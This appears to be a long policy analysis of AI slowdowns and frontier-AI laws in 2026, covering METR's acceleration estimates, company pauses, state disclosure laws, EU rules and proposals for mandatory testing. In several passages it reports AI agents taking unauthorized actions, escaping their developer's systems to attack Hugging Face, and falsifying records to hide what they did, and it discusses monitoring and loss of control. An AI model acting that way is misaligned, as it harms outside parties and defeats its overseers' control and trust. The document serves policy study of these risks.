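The case for slowing down soon depends partly on how fast progress is. In autumn 2026, METR investigated this at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz quotes much of the report, including METR's warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

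Progress that would have taken two years at the old rate takes about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, 12 months at twice that rate and 8 months at three times that rate.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It thought the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026, although other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop further gains in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in this finding.

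Outsiders can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything, while METR could disclose only that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one, which is possible, but readers have to take it on trust. Somewhat more reassuringly, he reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed.

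OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, though they measure something different. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But people still chose the research priorities, and agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that took them between four and eight hours. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI was mostly assisting them and was not yet doing much research by itself.

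The evidence therefore suggests that the speedup is real, but does not show that full recursive self-improvement is imminent. It is a fairly good reason to prepare now, because if METR's central estimate is right, an agreement that takes a year to negotiate would arrive after two years' worth of progress.

### What companies have done alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not give a total cost, but it reports that ongoing monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use when they run.

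In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do more safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", according to Altman and Brockman's post. It also delayed its stock market debut beyond 2026 while that work continued, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Anthropic had partly paused its own work in late summer, after its models entered outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model, switched to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

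On November 30, the day OpenAI published its two principles, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its latest model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. No particular incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if it held back everything for six weeks.

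Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although they had been trading for only 11 days and other news may have moved them.

Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new model to help build later ones. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates what these steps would gain, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

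| Step | Estimated delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. While Anthropic delays one training run, its researchers can keep making discoveries with the models they already have. A waiting period repeatedly interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. Delaying a training run may therefore gain the least time, even though it looks like the largest sacrifice.

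### What the extra time would buy

More time is useful only if developers are safer at the end of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. No developer paused, which Lawfare attributes to the usual problem that none could be confident the others would follow.

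Amodei thinks the request made little sense anyway, because developers could have done little with the time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can watch them fail and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

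AI assistance strengthens his argument. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away and a safety team completes one unit of work a month today. If better AI tools steadily raise that rate to three a month by the end, the team completes 24 units. If developers take 24 months to go through the same series of models, the team has each set of tools for twice as long and completes 48. A 12-month halt today would add only 12 units, because the team would spend it using today's tools. On these made-up numbers, slowing down adds twice as much safety work as stopping for the same delay.

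The calculation assumes that safety work mostly needs time, which may be wrong. Pachocki points out that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally come with progress in capability. For example, researchers couldn't read models' written reasoning until reasoning models existed. Some of the insights they need may require better models, in which case slowing down would delay those insights along with the danger. Even so, developers would have longer to apply each insight before the next model arrived.

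It is unclear whether developers would use the time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra just before the White House meeting because of concerns about unauthorized behavior in the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had described its improved safeguards about six weeks earlier, so the safety work had evidently not solved the problem.

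A deeper worry is that nobody knows how much time is enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says developers can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no reason for this confidence and does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and so favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the pause to negotiate with China.

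Tying a slowdown to results would reduce wasted time, though it can't settle how long the work will take. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent supported doing so. Anthropic's criteria for returning staff to their old teams and OpenAI's second principle follow a similar logic. A company that must demonstrate results before continuing can't simply wait for a date to pass. But if it also writes and grades its own test, competition gives it a reason to make the test easy.

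If only the leaders slow down, less careful rivals could also use the time to catch up. An agreement would then soon need more members to cover everyone capable of causing a disaster. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's acceleration. Some people think companies exaggerate the danger of rivals catching up. A participant in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* doubts that xAI is close to the frontier, since it sells much of its computing power to Anthropic, and suggests that Musk might join a serious pause. That may be right, but a company that paused alone would be risking its position on a guess about what its rivals would do.

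A last difficulty is that computing power, which Pachocki considers the main driver of progress, could keep growing during a pause. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips, and their computing power doubles each year. When they resume, they have four times as much as when they stopped, and could use it all in a single training run. The resulting model might be no more capable than the one they would have built by then without stopping. But they would have skipped the models in between, where they might have found the same faults while they were still fairly harmless.

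Gradual pacing largely avoids this jump, because developers keep building the models in between. After a halt, they could get a similar benefit by raising the limit on training runs in stages. But they would have to keep holding back for some time after the halt ended, when each would have unused chips and a strong reason to use them before the others did.

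## The case for disclosure rules, and the laws that contain them

A company can publish its safety rules without slowing down, so a law can require disclosure much more easily than a joint slowdown. Some people think the law should start with disclosure. Developers would have to truthfully report how they test for severe dangers, what they do about those dangers, and any serious accidents.

Disclosure rules are appealing partly because nobody yet knows which precautions work best. Reports from every frontier developer would give legislators evidence on which to base stricter rules, if those turn out to be necessary. Compliance should also cost little, because most of these companies already publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. A company can drop a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient,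 but if the law requires the company to follow what it has published, a court can enforce it.

### Two versions of the idea

Amodei argued for disclosure in the New York Times in 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He called the proposed ban "far too blunt an instrument", CNA reported, and asked for a national standard instead. Under that standard, developers of powerful models would have to adopt policies for testing them and disclose how they planned to deal with national security and other risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did something similar voluntarily, but Amodei thought their reasons for being open might weaken as models became more powerful. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

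Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wanted similar disclosure but less power for the states. He presented a draft federal law in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification describing how they intend their models to behave, including any political slant they build in and any changes they make for children.

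In exchange, states could not pass AI-specific laws on pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure for three years. Consumer protection, civil rights and other general laws would still apply to AI, as would the common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for negligence. The disclosure duties would remain after the bar on state laws expired.

Amodei and Ball are closer than they first appear. Amodei objected that a ban on state AI laws without a federal plan would leave nobody able to act, and Ball proposes a federal rule to fill that gap. But if Congress had passed Ball's draft promptly, Illinois could not have adopted its 2026 disclosure law. Ball thinks the pause would give the country time to work out what it wants from AI. The risk is that the federal rule is too weak and no state can improve on it until the three-year pause ends.

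Ball would cover companies based on their research spending, which is one of the better parts of his plan. Safe Superintelligence, which intends to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, spends enough on research that it would have to explain its safety measures. The states based their heaviest duties on revenue, so a company like that could easily escape them.

### What the state laws require

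Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin (2025). A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, with most of their wording taken from California's law.

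All three laws apply to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's Department of Technology must review this threshold every year. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the theft of unreleased models and the risks from models used only internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic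 risk from internal use, normally every three months.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Critics described in CalMatters (2025) object that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. A law about disasters is probably not the best place to deal with those harms, but a company can comply with it and still do a lot of damage.

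The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York unless it names its main owners in a statement filed with the office. The office can also write rules requiring more information, so it could fix some of the law's gaps without waiting for the legislature.

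The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules settle several things that the White House Accord left open, including what makes an auditor independent and whether the public will see the results. But the auditor only checks whether the company has met its legal duties and followed its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

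| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, for safety staff |
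| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public summary of incidents due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A company cannot punish them for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. An engineer on another team who notices the same problem could rely only on general whistleblower law.

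Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of that revenue. This may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it is unlikely to make one follow its framework when doing so would delay an important release. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for those that don't.

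Ball expects disclosure to be a modest burden, and for safety frameworks he is probably right. Other kinds of disclosure can be more burdensome. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 largely avoids this objection by letting companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. But the redacted parts may be the most useful evidence.

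### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has larger fines and gives officials more power. It puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

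A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more concrete steps. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

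The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, enough to change a decision about safety.

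However, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside it. If he is right, the Act would not have covered the internal model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. California's law goes further, at least on paper, because it requires frameworks and risk summaries to cover internal use.

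### SB 53's first year

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity, as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this classification should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have them in place. OpenAI replied that high cyber capability alone did not trigger those safeguards, but admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

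This is partly what supporters of disclosure hoped for. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct because both were public. But OpenAI had written the promise itself, and the argument became about what the promise meant. A law that enforces a company's own words gives the company a reason to choose vague ones. The company can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

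The Hugging Face attack was a more serious test of SB 53, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Similar breaches at Anthropic and Meta did not qualify either. The public learned about all of them because the companies chose to disclose them.

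Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how such a large incident could fall outside the law. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use the same list. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires no injury, but it has three conditions that an incident must meet together:

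- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.
- The way it did so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI had not designed its test to bring out an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside investigators later found that some agents had falsified records, which makes the case for reporting somewhat stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote or when the official testified. The third condition remains the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

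Under such a test, a company may need to investigate just to find out whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report anything unexpected that reveals advanced capabilities in dangerous areas or a failure of safety measures, whether or not it caused harm. Their proposal seems better than the current rule, since the point of a report is to warn officials before harm happens. It would produce more reports about minor problems, but these could be brief, and companies could send the less urgent ones in regular batches.

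Even if the attack had qualified, the report could have been very short. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Officials might not have learned how the agents escaped or whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

The quarterly summaries on internal models have a similar weakness. A company must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this sort of rule can reward companies for assessing less. A developer's own framework may commit it to more than the law requires, but the developer writes that framework.

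State agencies may not be able to share everything they learn. New York's law expressly lets its new office pass summaries about internal models to other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not those summaries. A state emergency agency could therefore receive an early sign of a national security problem without clear authority to pass it to the federal officials best able to deal with it.

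After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the rules to require more than reporting. The request is some evidence that disclosure rules do not burden the largest companies much, though OpenAI was also under considerable pressure. State attorneys general (2026) had written to it on August 4, threatening "decisive action" to protect their residents.

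California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The claims described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rest on older, general laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, which would break the state's unfair competition law, and that the testing itself was a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation.

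According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, SB 53's incident reports missed a pattern that the office learned of by other means. The office had investigated OpenAI and served it with a subpoena, which can demand much more than the few lines SB 53 requires. Even so, OpenAI had not answered all of the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

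OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has ruled on the allegations. If companies come to believe that candor mainly helps the people suing them, they may make fewer voluntary disclosures, which would make mandatory disclosure more important.

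SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, but it is hard for the public to tell how well the law is working because incident reports are exempt from public records law. California will publish the first anonymized summary of them in 2027 at the earliest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

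### Fifty state laws or one federal one

The Trump administration wants to end this kind of state lawmaking through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order's stated aim was to avoid 50 "discordant" state standards. But the order cannot itself cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

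In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Its legislative framework would also bar states from penalizing a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. States could still enforce general laws against AI companies, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

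The case for a single national set of rules is fairly strong in principle. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a strict law in one state can in effect govern the whole country, including people who had no vote on it. Fifty legislatures could also impose conflicting duties, and small companies would struggle most to comply. State agencies are also not well placed to judge national security threats, as Arnold and Llerena accept even though they want broader reporting laws.

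But these three laws are a weak example of the problem. Lawyers disagree about whether they amount to a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, think one is emerging, while Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, stresses that all three states use the same core template. The definitions are worded almost identically, though the deadlines, audits and filings differ. A company can handle most differences by following the strictest version. For example, a report that arrives within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. That works for disclosure, but it would fail if one state required what another prohibited.

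All three laws also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead, once the state has designated it as at least equally strict. Illinois requires the federal standard to include outside audits as well.

State officials respond to the call for preemption by saying that they are acting because the federal government has not. Before signing SB 315 on July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. In September the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the country's AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported, so their shared template already works somewhat like a national standard. Opponents could fairly answer that they object to three state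 legislatures setting policy for everyone.

The White House framework is a worse deal for supporters of disclosure than Ball's proposal, which would create permanent federal duties to disclose information to the public in return for three years without certain new state laws. The framework proposes no such duties for frontier developers, sets no end date for preemption, and recommends that Congress not create any new federal body to write AI rules. It also calls for national security agencies to understand frontier models, partly by consulting developers, but this would not inform the public.

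California's suit against OpenAI might survive under the framework, because it relies on general laws. But Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and a judge could see that as a state regulating AI development. SB 53 would probably not survive. Amodei's objection to the ten-year ban would then apply again, because states would lose their disclosure laws and Congress would not have replaced them.

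## The case for mandatory testing and a power to block models

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois let officials punish a company that hides a danger or breaks its own safety framework, but none lets them block a model because it is too dangerous. Some legislators, advocacy groups and frontier developers think somebody should have that power, and that outside experts should test the most capable models whether or not the developer agrees.

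Their argument has four steps:

1. If a model causes a disaster, most of the victims will be outside the company that built it.
2. A company that spends time and money preventing disasters loses ground to one that doesn't.
3. One careless company at the frontier is enough to endanger the public.
4. Publishing information about a danger does not remove it, so someone needs the power to step in.

### How well the argument holds up

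The claim about victims is the most secure. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and people killed by a biological weapon would have no contract with the developer whose model helped make it. The usual reply is that courts can make the developer pay. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei supports liability but wants regulation as well, and he says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that lost control of a model might also suffer, which gives it some reason to be careful. But its owners and staff would bear a tiny share of the harm from a worldwide disaster, and they would get a much larger share of the profits from a successful launch.

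Amodei thinks commercial pressure toward lower standards is real, but that a "Race to the Top" partly counteracts it, so careful companies do not always lose ground. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if the effect is strong, it probably works best for precautions that are easy to adopt and easy to see, since a rival has less reason to copy one that delays its next model by two months.

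Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, mainly because one company that fails to comply could put the public at risk. He is right if the company has a frontier model, but the same danger could come from developers abroad, whom a national law does not bind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. If so, testing American models would allow time to prepare for those capabilities but would not permanently keep them from careless people.

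Disclosure prevents some harm, because a company may fix a fault it would be embarrassed to publish. But outsiders have to understand what they read and then persuade the company to act. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026) that models are getting harder to oversee and understand as they become more powerful. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate on September 16 for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. They welcomed the companies' recent openness but noted that it goes only as far as the companies allow.

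The argument is therefore a fairly good reason to give someone the power to intervene. It is little help in deciding who that should be, what they should test, or how much evidence they should need before intervening.

### Anthropic's June framework

Until 2026 Amodei mostly argued for disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind because he thought the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could now threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

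Anthropic published a proposed law with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold matches the European Union's. As in Dean Ball's draft law, a company with nothing to sell yet could be covered because of its spending. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, so it wants officials to review the thresholds every year and eventually measure capabilities instead.

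These developers would have four main duties or constraints:

- **Testing.** Qualified outsiders test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- **An outside evaluator.** Within six months of the rules taking effect, the developer hires at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would make it harder to pick a lenient one.
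- **Reporting.** The developer publishes a safety framework, issues a risk report at least every six months, and reports serious incidents within 15 days.
- **Blocking.** The government can block or reverse a release if the outside assessment shows an unacceptable risk.

The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four tested risks and add protections against political favoritism. Otherwise a president could use a safety law to punish a company for unrelated reasons, or to help its competitors.

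The fifteen-day deadline for incident reports is long, five times what New York and Illinois will usually allow. A larger weakness is that the power to block applied only to deployment. A month later, a model that OpenAI had not released drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a more demanding law. It would still apply only to frontier developers, and Diario TI describes its five parts:

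1. **Risk assessments.** Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
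3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer accepts them, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. An agency such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the thresholds.

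The biggest change since June is that the proposal now covers internal training and use as well as release. A test just before release comes too late if a model can break out of its developer's systems during training, or if the developer is already using it to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that how developers secure, monitor and shape a model matters much more once it can build its own successor. Automated research was one of four risks to test for in June, but by November Amodei wanted a separate rule to slow it down.

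Amodei's view of state law also changed. Anthropic's June proposal accepted federal preemption of state laws if the federal rules were at least as strict. In November, Amodei wanted a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas.

Covering internal work would give officials much more power, since they could stop research years before it produced anything for sale. It would also be harder to enforce, because releases are public but only insiders can see what a company is doing with an unreleased model. The other four rules therefore depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

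The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Anthropic's own 14-day version as a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The comparison fits because the same wait has a larger effect when progress is faster. Suppose a developer needs each model's help to build the next. If a generation takes 12 months, a 90-day wait makes it about a quarter longer. If automation cuts that to three months, the same wait doubles the time per generation. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

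A developer could weaken the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of them "much more capable" than the last. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. Amodei does not propose values for the capability thresholds, so it is unclear how much his fifth principle would slow anyone down.

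Mowshowitz supports the five principles but doubts that risk reports and tests would change much by themselves. He does not know how a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy.

### Who would set the standards, and who could stop a model

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a rival proposal in July. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund a standards organization, and the federal government would supervise it. Reviews before release would start as voluntary but could later become a condition of selling a model.

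Amodei would give a federal agency immediate power to block models. Hassabis's organization could start work sooner, perhaps without waiting for Congress, and companies might share more with experts they had helped to choose. But it could not stop an unwilling company until membership became compulsory, and it may be reluctant to shut down a product because it would depend on the industry for money. Hassabis's proposal is probably better for developing tests quickly than for dealing with a developer that ignores the results.

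Altman compared his preferred institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. His U.S.-led forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. The standards would apply beyond American developers, but only if other countries wanted that access enough to comply.

In its September policy statement, written by Lehane, OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. It wants Congress to set these rules for a handful of well-resourced developers. OpenAI also supports shared standards for when development should slow down or stop, and in the meantime will start working with other companies on voluntary ones.

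The statement does not name a body that could order a company to stop. OpenAI promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough, but that leaves the decision with OpenAI. This is a large gap in an otherwise fairly detailed proposal, and Amodei and Hassabis are more specific about this.

The government was already acting without an established process. According to Axios, it intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, once with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Supporters of a law can reasonably argue that officials will block models in an emergency with or without one, and that a law would at least set out what evidence officials need and how companies can appeal.

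### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two other members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 cosponsors as of mid-November.

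The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three tiers of developer. In the table, revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
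| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire a yearly auditor; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

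A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. Verifiers could see unredacted records and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Their assessments would include models the developer uses only internally. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, although the developer would still choose which one to hire.

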